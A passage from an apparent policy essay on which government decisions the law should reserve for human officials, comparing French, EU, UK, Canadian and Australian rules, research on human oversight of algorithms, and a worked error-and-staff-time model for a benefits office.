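This serves the publicity requirement and, through it, accountability. If the system changed its rules overnight, the office could not say what policy it was applying. The test covers a fraud model that adjusts its weights after every case. Read literally, it does not cover a model that engineers trained once and then froze, even if nobody understands the result, because a frozen model does not revise anything. The duty to explain may still cover that model, but the office might meet that duty by showing the carer how her postcode affected her score, which would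 not be a legal reason to refuse her.

The French test also does not cover discretion. An office's fixed, published points table for deciding which dying people's debts to write off would pass it.

### Solely automated decisions in the EU

The 1978 law was the model for a provision in the EU's 1995 data protection directive, which later became Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). When the European Commission explained its proposal in 1992, it raised a concern about accountability, that people would abdicate their own responsibilities by giving too much weight to a computer's apparently objective result. The EU's Court of Justice has since described the purpose as protecting people from the particular risks of automated processing, so Article 22 is now justified by both accountability and protection from those risks.

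Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for consent, for contracts, and for decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Because governments can write such laws, Article 22 mainly requires a state to legislate before automating. Daly, in *Accountable Automated Decision-making*, concludes that the GDPR does not constrain public administration particularly hard, since many different safeguards could count as suitable.

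The word "solely" creates the main difficulty. After a lender refused her a loan, a German woman asked SCHUFA, the credit agency that had scored her, how it had reached the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but would not disclose the weights, arguing that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing a score is an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody could have given her a proper answer, because the lender that made the decision did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

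By the same reasoning, Article 22 should cover a benefits office whose staff refuse nearly everyone with a fraud score above 75%, even though an officer signs each letter. It may well not cover a model like the Dutch tax office's, which selected files for officials to examine, because opening a file does not change anyone's legal position, even though the consequences may be large.

The Court also did not specify how much reliance is too much, so a careful officer who follows a system she knows to be accurate may count as an automaton under the test.

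### Britain's replacement

Britain has kept the concept of a solely automated decision but changed the rules for such decisions. Erskine-Fox describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. The new system does not apply to decisions made before 5 February 2026.

Under Article 22C of the UK GDPR, a person facing a significant automated decision must be able to get information about it, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22B keeps a stricter rule for decisions that use sensitive data, including health data. This stricter rule would affect the carer's claim, because the office has to establish that her father is disabled.

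Article 22C no longer reserves the decision for a person, but it still requires that a person be available to respond, so it fits the accountability argument better than its critics might expect. This may be enough when a rule dictates the refusal. When the refusal is discretionary, Article 22C has the same weakness as every scheme that lets the algorithm decide first, because it does nothing for claimants who never ask for a person. Before the reform passed, Civil Service World's *For AI to serve the public, we need comprehensive reform* (2025) criticised it for quietly weakening an already imperfect backstop.

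Article 22C applies to a decision letter that no official has read. Samiul Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that it does not cover a decision in which an official was meaningfully involved but a system still shaped the outcome. A claimant in that position must rely on older public law, including the official's duty to make reasonable inquiries.

The limit is also easy to change. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* notes that a minister can specify by regulation which decisions count as significant and can vary the safeguards. This may be convenient when technology changes quickly, but a protection against automated decisions by government is worth less if a minister can adjust it.

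### Lines drawn by risk

Canada's federal government reserves some decisions for humans on the basis of risk. Officials complete a questionnaire about a planned system and its effects on people's rights, health and finances, and the score places the system in one of four levels. At the upper levels, a human must make the final decision. The EU AI Act, by contrast, requires human oversight of high-risk systems but does not reserve the decision itself for a human.

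The Canadian test covers systems that could cause lasting harm, even if the decision is entirely rule-bound. But Daly thinks a scheme like Robodebt might have counted as low-impact because its debts were reversible. The Australian government did eventually repay the money, but the possibility of reversal was little help to a mother who could not afford her daughter's medical care.

Australia may adopt a limit of this kind. On 7 September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill. According to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), it would require human oversight and the power to override the system for "high-risk decisions", a fast right of review, and a public register of systems. At least 23 agencies use automated decision-making, and only four disclosed it on their websites, according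 to her *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

Chaney's main example is a tool that sets the level of aged-care funding. In a speech to parliament quoted in The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026), she said that for most of a year, staff who believed a result was wrong could not change it. Brennan and colleagues count 834 requests for review by March 2026. The government has since allowed staff to correct results that are "clearly incorrect", but the tool's result still stands in doubtful cases.

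The bill would cover this tool, assuming aged-care funding counts as high-risk. It might miss a small discretionary decision, such as whether to write off a recent widow's $300 debt. The potential harm is slight, but someone has to judge how much her circumstances matter.

In July the government announced plans for a framework for federal agencies under the Attorney-General. *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (Pollock, 2026) links the framework to the aim of fair, accurate and transparent decisions. A system could meet that aim without any official answering for a particular case, so the government still has to decide which decisions to reserve for officials.

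Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) also favours limits based on risk. It recommends banning the most dangerous uses of AI and regulating the others in a "principled and risk-based way". The committee is particularly concerned that people harmed by AI cannot get redress, which is partly a concern about accountability. A risk-based law would address this concern only for systems that someone had already classified as dangerous enough.

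### A tax penalty, a parole decision and a parking permit

Engin and colleagues would reserve for humans any decision that involves fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences or contextual moral judgement. These four criteria leave much to the reader's interpretation, as applying them to three ordinary decisions shows.

A fixed £100 penalty for a late tax return is coercive, so on a strict reading of Engin and colleagues' criteria a person must impose it. It also takes property, which European human rights law protects. Yet the tax office can refund the money, and counting the days requires no moral judgement. Judgement becomes necessary only if the taxpayer replies, for example, that her son was in hospital, and somebody has to decide whether that is a reasonable excuse. A sensible law would let the computer impose the penalty and reserve the decision about the excuse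 for an official. The criteria produce that result only if the reader applies them to each question within the decision and ignores minor coercion.

A penalty for deliberately hiding income is different, even when the sum is similar, because it requires a finding about what the taxpayer intended. Intent is a question of fact, but a person accused of dishonesty might also reasonably want the accusation to come from somebody who believes it.

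A parole decision appears to meet all four criteria. It concerns liberty, it can keep someone in prison by force, nobody can give back the lost months, and the board may have to judge whether remorse is real. But the boundaries are unclear here too. Someone first has to calculate when the prisoner becomes eligible, and a 90-day error in that calculation can take away as much liberty as a bad decision by the board. Under the fundamental rights criterion, a human would have to do this calculation, although a computer would do it better.

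Either choice can also cause irreversible harm. A prisoner wrongly refused parole loses time, while wrongly granting parole may lead to someone's death. Irreversibility is therefore a sign that the decision is serious, but it does not help the board make it. Taken literally, the criterion covers almost every decision, because even a week spent waiting for a parking permit cannot be recovered.

Some parking decisions require more judgement than others. A resident's permit should be easy to decide, because it depends on whether the applicant lives on the street and owns the car. But many councils also issue badges to disabled drivers, and an official may have to judge how much difficulty a person has in walking. That decision affects whether the person can leave home, which some would call a fundamental right. And if a council may grant permits to non-residents in special circumstances, someone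 has to decide whether a carer who drives to her father's house every day qualifies.

The table compares how each test would treat the simplest version of each decision if that test were the only one in force.

| Test | £100 late-filing penalty | Parole | Resident's parking permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion or margin of judgement (Germany) | Computer may decide | Official must decide | Computer may decide |
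| System that revises its own rules (France, for administrative decisions) | Computer may decide by rules the office controls | Same | Same |
| Solely automated (EU) | Computer may decide if a law authorises it with safeguards | Same | Same |
| Solely automated (UK) | Computer may decide, with safeguards | Same | Same |
| Level of potential harm (Canada) | Computer may probably decide | Official must decide | Computer may decide |
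| Any of the four criteria, read strictly | Official must decide | Official must decide | Official must decide, because lost time is irreversible |

French judges actually decide on parole, and the EU and Britain have separate data protection rules for criminal justice, but the comparison still exposes a weakness. A test based only on the system, or only on whether a person took part, treats parole and parking decisions alike. The four criteria, read strictly, also treat them alike, by reserving both for humans. A legislature that believes some decisions need a human therefore has to describe those decisions.

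### Whether parliament can authorise the delegation

Someone who holds a statutory power usually cannot pass it on unless a statute allows it. Daly suggests that this is why Canada and Britain have passed laws that let computers make certain decisions. British tax law used to give "an officer" the power to impose some penalties, and tribunals disagreed about whether a computer could impose them. Parliament settled the matter in the Finance Act 2020, which allowed computers to do so with retrospective effect.

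The lack of such authority can hurt the citizen. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that seemed to let him settle his debt, including interest, for a lump sum. He paid, and the tax office then pursued him for the interest. Most of the judges held that the letter was not a decision, and so did not bind the agency, because nobody had gone through "a mental process of reaching a conclusion". A statute that treats the computer's output as the agency's decision would have protected the taxpayer.

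Authorisation is therefore useful, but Daly cautions that every other requirement of administrative law still applies. Authorisation also leaves open how much a legislature may delegate. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on American administrative law to consider when AI systems should help govern AI. Two of the rules the paper discusses apply just as well to a benefits office. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it must be especially explicit when it delegates a question of major importance.

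A law that lets an agency use computers for "any decision under this Act" would fail a comparable standard. Australia's NDIS law comes close. It lists a few provisions for automation, mostly about paying claims, but the minister can add any other provision of the Act by a legal instrument that parliament may strike down. If the provision involves discretion, the minister need only be satisfied that adding it is "appropriate". Brennan and colleagues object that this could in theory lead to total automation of the scheme. The government explains that it has not yet worked out how to automate the other decisions. Brennan and colleagues reply that, in that case, parliament should not authorise their automation.

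The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2025) notes that the parliamentary committees that check bills generally expect the Act itself to identify which decisions a computer may make. The committees have the stronger argument, because a parliament that authorises systems nobody has designed is no better informed than Robodebt's ministers, who approved a proposal that left out how the scheme worked.

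John Locke argued in 1689 that the people had given the legislature the power to make laws, not to make legislators. A computer that applies a £16,000 savings limit makes no law, but a learning system that works out for itself which illnesses excuse a debt comes much closer to doing so. This may be the best justification for the French rule. Parliaments have long let ministers and agencies make detailed rules, which weakens the comparison, but those rule-makers can appear before a committee and defend what they wrote.

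Statutes usually respond by attributing the computer's decision to a person. In the NDIS, the law treats it "for all purposes" as the chief executive's. This guarantees that a claimant has somebody to appeal against, and it is fairly accurate if the computer followed the chief executive's published procedure. But if a learning system had refused to write off a debt, the law would be attributing to the chief executive a judgement that nobody had made. Legal Theory Blog's *Ardeleanu on Algorithmic Administrative Authority* (2026) presents a related argument. Anca-Monica Ardeleanu finds it increasingly hard to maintain that officials are always the final decision-makers, but argues that an algorithm cannot hold authority, because it has no legal standing.

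A democrat may find these limits presumptuous. The accountability objection depends on public power belonging to the citizens, so it seems odd to use it to overrule their elected parliament when parliament has openly decided to let a computer write off debts. Parliament can also repeal the law if the citizens change their minds.

This is a strong reply to the claim that automation usurps the public's authority, because an open and specific vote authorises the automation and gives voters somebody to blame. It is a weaker reply to the individual claimant who says that the state owes her a reason for the refusal in her own case. A majority can decide how generous the state should be to people in debt, but it is less clear that it can waive an explanation on behalf of the few who will need one. Whether she can enforce her claim against parliament depends on the constitution. Where no court can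 strike down a statute, she can use it only as an argument about how members should vote.

### Override powers and the price of a breach

A well-chosen limit can still fail if too few people have the power to correct decisions. The NDIS law lets the chief executive replace a computer's decision with a better one, but forbids her to delegate any of her powers over automation. The government wanted to keep responsibility at the top of the agency. But the agency processes more than 660,000 claims a day. If the computer got one in a thousand wrong, the chief executive alone would have more than 660 decisions a day to replace.

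Brennan and colleagues fear a bottleneck in which ordinary staff can see a mistake but cannot correct it. They also note that the official who can correct it has no duty to consider anyone's request. Claimants keep any review rights the Act already gave them, but some decisions never carried any. A better provision would make one named person responsible for the system while letting trained officers reverse individual results.

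A limit also needs a consequence for breaking it. French law makes a wholly automated decision void if the office fails to tell the person that an algorithm made it. The NDIS law requires a similar statement in any notice the agency already has to send, but omitting it does not invalidate the decision. A decision is also not invalid merely because the chief executive failed to take reasonable steps to ensure that the system makes only decisions she could lawfully make herself.

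The Australian government defends this by arguing that doubt about thousands of decisions a day could interrupt people's support. That is a real danger, and cancelling a decision would hurt a participant whose claim had succeeded. But a duty that an agency can ignore without consequence is a weak form of accountability on Bovens's definition. The law could instead leave such decisions in force until the person affected asks for a new one, and then require an official to make it. Nobody's payments would stop, and an agency that ignored the rule would have to redo the work.

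The wording also has to prevent agencies from getting around the limit by giving a person a nominal role. In 2025 the Australian government announced that NDIS staff would interview participants and enter the answers into an assessment tool called I-CAN. Its spokesperson said this was "not an automated system", because trained assessors would carry out the assessments. According to press reports that Brennan and colleagues cite, the assessors would not be able to change the resulting budget and could only ask for a new assessment with different inputs. A law that reserves a decision for an official should therefore require that the official be able to change the outcome.

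## Checking that the responsible official really decides, and counting the cost

An official who has the power to change an outcome may still never use it. Suppose that by law only a named officer may refuse a claim, and she is free to overrule the system. Each morning the system sends her 75 recommended refusals, and by evening she has signed them all. The chain of authorisation formally runs from her to the minister and on to the voters, but she may know little more about the claims than the minister does.

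Most laws on the subject do little to prevent this. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and similar texts that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasize that the official keeps discretion. Only seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, and none of those defines the word precisely.

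Green mainly criticizes these policies for assuming that people can oversee algorithms, when most of the research he reviews suggests that they can't. People follow incorrect recommendations and overrule correct ones. Explanations can make them trust a bad recommendation more, and training reduces over-reliance but doesn't eliminate it. It is also odd for an agency to buy a system because it predicts better than the staff do, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes.

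This criticism is about outcomes, but it also matters to the accountability argument, because an officer who signs whatever the system recommends has no reasons of her own to give a tribunal.

Green also argues that oversight policies do harm, because they make people comfortable with systems that no agency should be using. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence under appeal because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score is pointless if it cannot change any sentence, and that if it can, its use needs a better defence than the judge's freedom to ignore it. *Humans in the Loop*, from the London public-sector innovation body LOTI, similarly warns that councils may take on riskier systems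 because they believe an officer has dealt with the risk.

### What people do with a machine's advice

Some recent experiments support Green's pessimism. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between two applicants for a job or a loan. Some worked alone, while others got recommendations from either a system that ignored gender and nationality or one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the people using the biased system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but these participants were still as likely to follow it as others were to follow the fair system.

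Following the biased system was not necessarily careless, because it was the more accurate of the two and participants earned more when the people they chose performed well. This is still a concern for the public sector, because officials also have targets to meet. EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission team, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. This is awkward for the Commission, since human oversight is one of the AI Act's main safeguards.

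How much people defer varies a good deal. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public on identification tasks. When an AI gave wrong advice on an easy task, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public. The difference may be due to training or to the kind of person who becomes a cadet.

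Some professionals hardly defer to risk scores. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. The workers ignored scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to very high or very low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said it gave too much weight to old records and lacked context, and they were unlikely to change their decision to match it. The social workers in Grimon and Mills's trial did not simply follow the score either, but they consulted it in at least 73% of decisions.

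Agreement rates alone tell us little. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites a trial in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Neither figure shows whether the judges or participants thought about the cases, or whether they were right.

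A more encouraging experiment involved a task quite close to benefits work. When someone sued over a debt does not respond, the creditor can ask the court for a default judgment, and court staff must check that the paperwork meets the law. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant that assesses whether the case meets each legal requirement and highlights the passages in the file that support its assessment. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review 12 real cases each, with or without the assistant. The assistant raised accuracy on the average requirement by about 5.3 percentage points and reduced the time taken by 26%.

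The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but accepted a few in cases that unaided students got right. On six of the seven requirements, students using the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone, although that difference may be due to chance. The highlighted passages probably helped, because students could check the recommendation against the document.

Design also affects what people do when the AI is wrong. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people reporting illegal online content had to choose the legal provision it violated. Some had an "evaluative" assistant, which set out evidence for and against the options instead of defending one answer. When the AI had made an error, they chose the right provision 28 percentage points more often than people who got a conventional explanation. The participants were members of the public, but they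 had to compare the possible answers and choose one, as an official should.

Green's general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms now looks too strong. His narrower point, that an agency should check whether its own staff can oversee an algorithm before relying on them to do so, looks stronger than ever because the results vary so much between settings.

### Blame without control

Naming a human can also lead people to blame the wrong person. Green describes how Detroit police arrested a man solely because a facial recognition system had wrongly matched his face. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers' investigation. The police chief also blamed the officers, saying that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and that the detective and the commanding officer had faced discipline. Yet he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that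 the chief and the companies were more responsible than the officers because they chose to put such a system into use.

Green accepts that the detective could have investigated more thoroughly. Under Bovens's definition, several people can owe an account of the same event to different forums, so disciplining a detective need not excuse the chief. In practice it often does, because a careless arrest is much easier to notice than a careless purchase.

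Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, calls the reliance on a final reviewer the "oversight fallacy". By the time the reviewer sees an output, other people have already chosen the system's goals, its data and the trade-offs between those goals. The benefits officer with 75 refusals on her screen did not choose the score at which the system recommends refusal, and may not know what it is.

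*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out two conditions that help identify who is really in control. "Tracking" means that the system's behaviour responds to human reasons. "Tracing" means that its behaviour leads back to a person who understood the system and could influence it. The tracing condition is not met if the agency names a manager as responsible who neither understands the system nor can change it. By this standard, the benefits officer is the wrong person to blame for the threshold, though she may still have to answer questions about a payslip if she had time to read it.

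Organisations can shift responsibility in the same way. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the bodies that use their systems, which are often less able to identify risks or prevent harm. For example, a council could have to answer for a flaw in a model that its supplier never let it inspect.

The prospect of blame also changes how reviewers behave. According to its public register entry, Avola, a decision-support tool used in the Netherlands, leaves the final decision to the caseworker. One participant in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) pointed out that the register cannot show the conditions in which caseworkers make that decision. A caseworker may be short of time, and may have to justify departing from Avola's recommendation in a report that quality assurance staff check. If she disagrees with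 Avola and turns out to be wrong, the mistake is entirely hers. Since agreeing brings her no extra work or blame, a prudent caseworker with a long queue will usually agree.

### What an official needs in order to decide

To decide a claim herself, an official needs authority, information, time and reasons of her own. Staff in Australian aged care plainly lacked authority, since for most of a year they could see that a result was wrong but could not change it. The problem is harder to notice when an official has the power to disagree with the system but is worse off if she does, as may be the case with Avola. One sign is that the office requires a written justification for overruling the system but none for following it. Asking for reasons in both cases, at least in a random sample, would remove this incentive to agree.

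The official needs to see the claimant's file as well as the system's account of it. Canada's immigration department has used a tool called Chinook since 2018 to condense visa applications so that officers can decide them faster. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) report in *Is This Not Enough?* that immigration lawyers and advocates worried about officers relying on the condensed version, and about refusals that used standard templates and seemed unconnected to the evidence. The department maintains that Chinook is only a spreadsheet tool and makes no decisions. That may well be true, but an officer who reads only the condensed version is relying on a summary that somebody else designed. An agency could check for this by recording how often officers open the original documents before refusing an application.

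An official also cannot decide cases that never reach her. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) observes that human oversight depends partly on which outputs go to reviewers. If a benefits system sends an officer only low-confidence cases, nobody will examine the claims it wrongly refuses with high confidence, however careful she is.

A human decision can be nominal even when no computer is involved, if the official has too little time. According to Worledge and colleagues, attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend about four minutes on each debt case, although they must verify more than a dozen requirements in a file of about 55 pages. Law students the researchers had trained to annotate such files took 14 minutes. In a sample of 92 requests, the researchers found six with defects that should have prevented any judgment, but the court had rejected none of the 92 on the grounds they examined. A law reserving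 these judgments for humans would not have changed this, because humans were already making them.

Whether the official has reasons of her own is the hardest thing to check. A reasonable test is whether she could explain the refusal to the claimant without mentioning the recommendation. One promising aid that Green lists is having people reach a preliminary decision before they see the system's output. If the official then changes her mind, the office can see what changed it. This takes longer and won't save the office money.

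Frequent agreement with a good system does not show that nobody is really deciding, though some regulators' guidance treats it as a sign of this. If a system is wrong in 3% of cases, a perfect reviewer agrees with it in the other 97%. Green adds that if an agency trusts a system so little that officials must constantly override it, the agency should improve the system or stop using it. A better way to test whether an officer is deciding is to plant deliberate errors, say 20, among the real outputs and see whether she approves them all, in which case she is not. The agency should remove the planted errors before any letters go to claimants.

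### What the law expects an official to know

English law already requires decision-makers to ask themselves the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information they need to answer it. In the 1970s a newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, decided to keep its grammar schools instead of carrying out its predecessor's plan to replace them. The education secretary thought the council could not select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, and ordered it to go ahead with the old plan. When the case reached the House of Lords, Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had met these requirements. He had not, because he never established whether the council could manage without the teachers.

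Samiul Huq argues that this "Tameside duty" applies to officials who rely on AI. If a system materially influences a decision, reasonable inquiry should cover the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How much an official must find out depends on the statute and on how heavily she relies on the output. The duty would matter most where Article 22C gives a claimant no help because an official was meaningfully involved. An officer who refused the carer partly because of a fraud score would need to know, for instance, what the score predicts and whether anyone has tested it on claims like the carer's.

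The duty is not demanding. In a 2014 case about the remains of Richard III, the High Court explained that the public authority mainly decides how far to inquire. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed. The administrative lawyer Paul Craig questions whether that standard is strict enough for AI. Samiul Huq thinks it is, because when an official relies substantially on a system, its reliability may become central to whether her decision is rational. The Court of Appeal has held that the wider an official's discretion is, the more important it is that she has the relevant information. The duty should therefore be strongest for discretionary decisions.

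In rule-bound decisions, the duty to make proper inquiries may discourage an officer from forming her own view of a claim. If she learns that the system errs less often than she does, she has a good reason to sign whatever it recommends. In discretionary decisions, the same inquiries may lead her to rely on the system less, because no test can show that it gives a dying woman's illness the correct weight against her debt.

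### Approval before anyone uses the system

Green would move the main check from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm in important decisions, an agency would have to justify the use in writing, showing that it does not violate fundamental rights, that the system is trustworthy enough for what is at stake, and that the decision does not need more discretion than an algorithm allows. If staff are to work with the system, the agency would also need evidence that they can. Green suggests testing this in the laboratory, first with members of the public because that is quick and cheap, and then with practitioners.

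The agency would have to publish the justification and could not use the system until the public or an elected body had approved it. Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018.

Under Green's scheme, how much a machine should do depends on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs. A trustworthy system can handle most or all of a decision that needs little discretion, and too much human involvement may make such decisions worse. People should make the decisions that need a lot of discretion, and a trustworthy system should help them only if rigorous research shows that it improves their decisions. An untrustworthy system should have no part in these high-discretion decisions.

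Approval in advance would make it harder to blame a reviewer for a system that should never have gone into use. It might also have helped with Robodebt, since the proposal to ministers left out income averaging, and a published justification would have let outsiders ask how the debts arose. But like a minister's promise to answer for a system, it would not tell the carer why the state refused her. A legislature that wants both to keep out bad systems and to give people reasons for decisions needs approval in advance for the system and a real decision-maker for the cases that call for judgement.

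### A benefits office with 100,000 decisions a year

An invented example helps compare the errors and staff time each alternative involves. Suppose a benefits office makes 100,000 decisions a year. Rules determine 80,000 of them, and the other 20,000 involve discretion. Officials get 8% of all decisions wrong and a machine gets 3% wrong, by the same standard. For the discretionary decisions, "wrong" covers only factual mistakes and unlawful outcomes. An official takes 45 minutes to decide a case properly and 6 minutes to check the machine's output.

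If the machine decides every case and officials check each output, they might overrule it 5,000 times and be right in 30% of those cases. They would then correct 1,500 of the machine's 3,000 errors but turn 3,500 correct decisions into wrong ones, leaving the office with 5,000 errors.

| Design | Errors a year | Officials' hours | Who can give reasons for a discretionary refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
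| Officials decide every case | 8,000 | 75,000 | The official who decided |
| Machine decides every case | 3,000 | None, apart from appeals | Nobody |
| Machine decides, officials check each output for 6 minutes | 5,000 | 10,000 | The reviewer, if she formed a view |
| Machine decides the 80,000 rule-bound cases, officials the 20,000 discretionary ones | 4,000 | 15,000 | The official who decided |

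Automating every decision produces the fewest errors. An officer can still explain a rule-bound refusal from the file, and the minister can answer for the choice of system. But discretionary refusals are then made without any person's judgement.

If officials decide every case, each claimant can point to a person who made the decision, though in most cases that person only compared the claimant's savings with a fixed limit. This takes about 50 full-time staff, if each works 1,500 hours a year, and adds 5,000 errors a year. If half of those are wrongful refusals, 2,500 more people a year go without money they are entitled to, at least for a time.

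Checking every output is the worst trade-off of the four options. It takes 10,000 hours and produces 2,000 more errors than the machine alone. Officials sign each decision after only six minutes, too little time to really decide. Their names are then on 1,500 machine errors that they missed and 3,500 errors that they introduced, which makes them easy to blame. Giving them 45 minutes per case would make a real decision possible, but would take 75,000 hours, as many as having no machine at all.

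Splitting the cases takes 15,000 hours of work, or about ten staff. Officials make 1,600 errors in the 20,000 discretionary cases and the machine makes 2,400 in the rest. Together that is 1,000 more errors than the machine would make alone, or one for every 20 discretionary cases, and in return 20,000 people get a decision from someone who can answer for it. If officials took over the other 80,000 cases as well, they would add errors at the same rate, but each of those decisions would gain much less from having a human make it. Someone who treats accountability as a reason to be weighed could therefore accept the extra errors in the discretionary cases but not in the others.

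### Which assumptions drive the result

How well the checking design works depends mostly on how often reviewers are right when they override the machine. The 5,000 overrides reduce errors only if more than half of them are right. Reviewers who are right in 30% of overrides are not incompetent, since overruling outputs at random would make them right only 3% of the time. If officials decided every case without seeing the machine's answer, and their errors were independent of the machine's, they would disagree with it about 10,500 times and be right in about 26% of those disagreements. So 30% is roughly what to expect from officials who trust their own judgement over that of a more accurate machine.

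Better evidence can make reviewers much more accurate. If the office gave its staff something like the default judgment assistant, which shows the relevant passage in the file, they might overrule only 1,000 outputs and be right 70% of the time. Errors would then fall to 2,600, fewer than the machine makes alone. The office would need to test this on its own staff first, as Green recommends.

An algorithm's advantage over officials is an assumption that an agency has to test in its own office. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a field experiment in Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where either managers or an algorithm assigned cases to analysts. When the algorithm replaced the managers, the share of cases that analysts finished on time fell by 5 percentage points. Merely suggesting a completion date for a case raised that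 share by about 4 points. Assigning cases is different from deciding claims, but the experiment shows that an algorithm can do worse than the officials it replaces.

Error rates also probably differ between the two types of case. Suppose the machine still makes 3,000 errors in total, but 2,000 of them are in the 20,000 discretionary cases. Handing those cases to officials with an 8% error rate reduces the total to 2,600, so the office becomes both more accurate and more accountable. If officials instead get 16% of the discretionary cases wrong and the machine's error rate is 3% for both types, the split produces 5,600 errors, which is more than one extra error for every eight cases officials decide. An office that knows only its average error rates cannot tell which of these situations it is in.

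The six-minute figure is realistic. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026), a simulation study of American food benefits, cites a state where experienced caseworkers spent under 5 minutes per case when they checked only income, and would have needed about 7.5 minutes to check more. The 45-minute figure is more of a guess. If a proper decision took 14 minutes, as careful annotation did in Los Angeles, the 20,000 discretionary cases would need about 4,700 hours, less than half the time needed to check every case for six minutes.

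Chohlas-Wood also simulates reversing the usual roles, so that officials decide first, an AI system flags possible mistakes, and a human reviewer checks each flag before any money goes out. This could reduce the number of errors in officials' decisions on the 20,000 discretionary cases. Suppose half of their 1,600 errors leave some trace in the file, such as a wage that does not match the payslip. On the study's assumptions, the system would flag 80% of those, one flag in five would be false, and reviewers would correct 80% of the real errors they checked. The office would then avoid about 510 errors by checking 800 flags, which would take 67 hours at 5 minutes each.

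The split would reduce total errors from 4,000 to about 3,500, and the official would still be the one who weighed the illness against the debt. But these rates are assumptions, and Chohlas-Wood describes AI's ability to find such errors as largely unproven. The system also cannot flag what nobody reported, such as income from an undisclosed job.

All these totals treat a wrongful refusal and a wrongful payment as equally bad. If reviewers could only overrule refusals, all 5,000 overrides would turn refusals into payments. The total would still be 5,000 errors, but another 1,500 entitled people would be paid, along with 3,500 who were not entitled. Even a government that preferred this result would have to ask whether six minutes of review had given any of those claimants a person who could explain the decision.

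Finally, the split works only if someone can tell routine cases from discretionary ones. If the machine sorts the cases and mistakes one discretionary case in ten for a routine one, 2,000 people a year will get an automated decision when an official should have decided, and the error figures may not show it. Claimants need a way to say that their case is not routine, as German taxpayers can by writing in the free-text field on a tax return.
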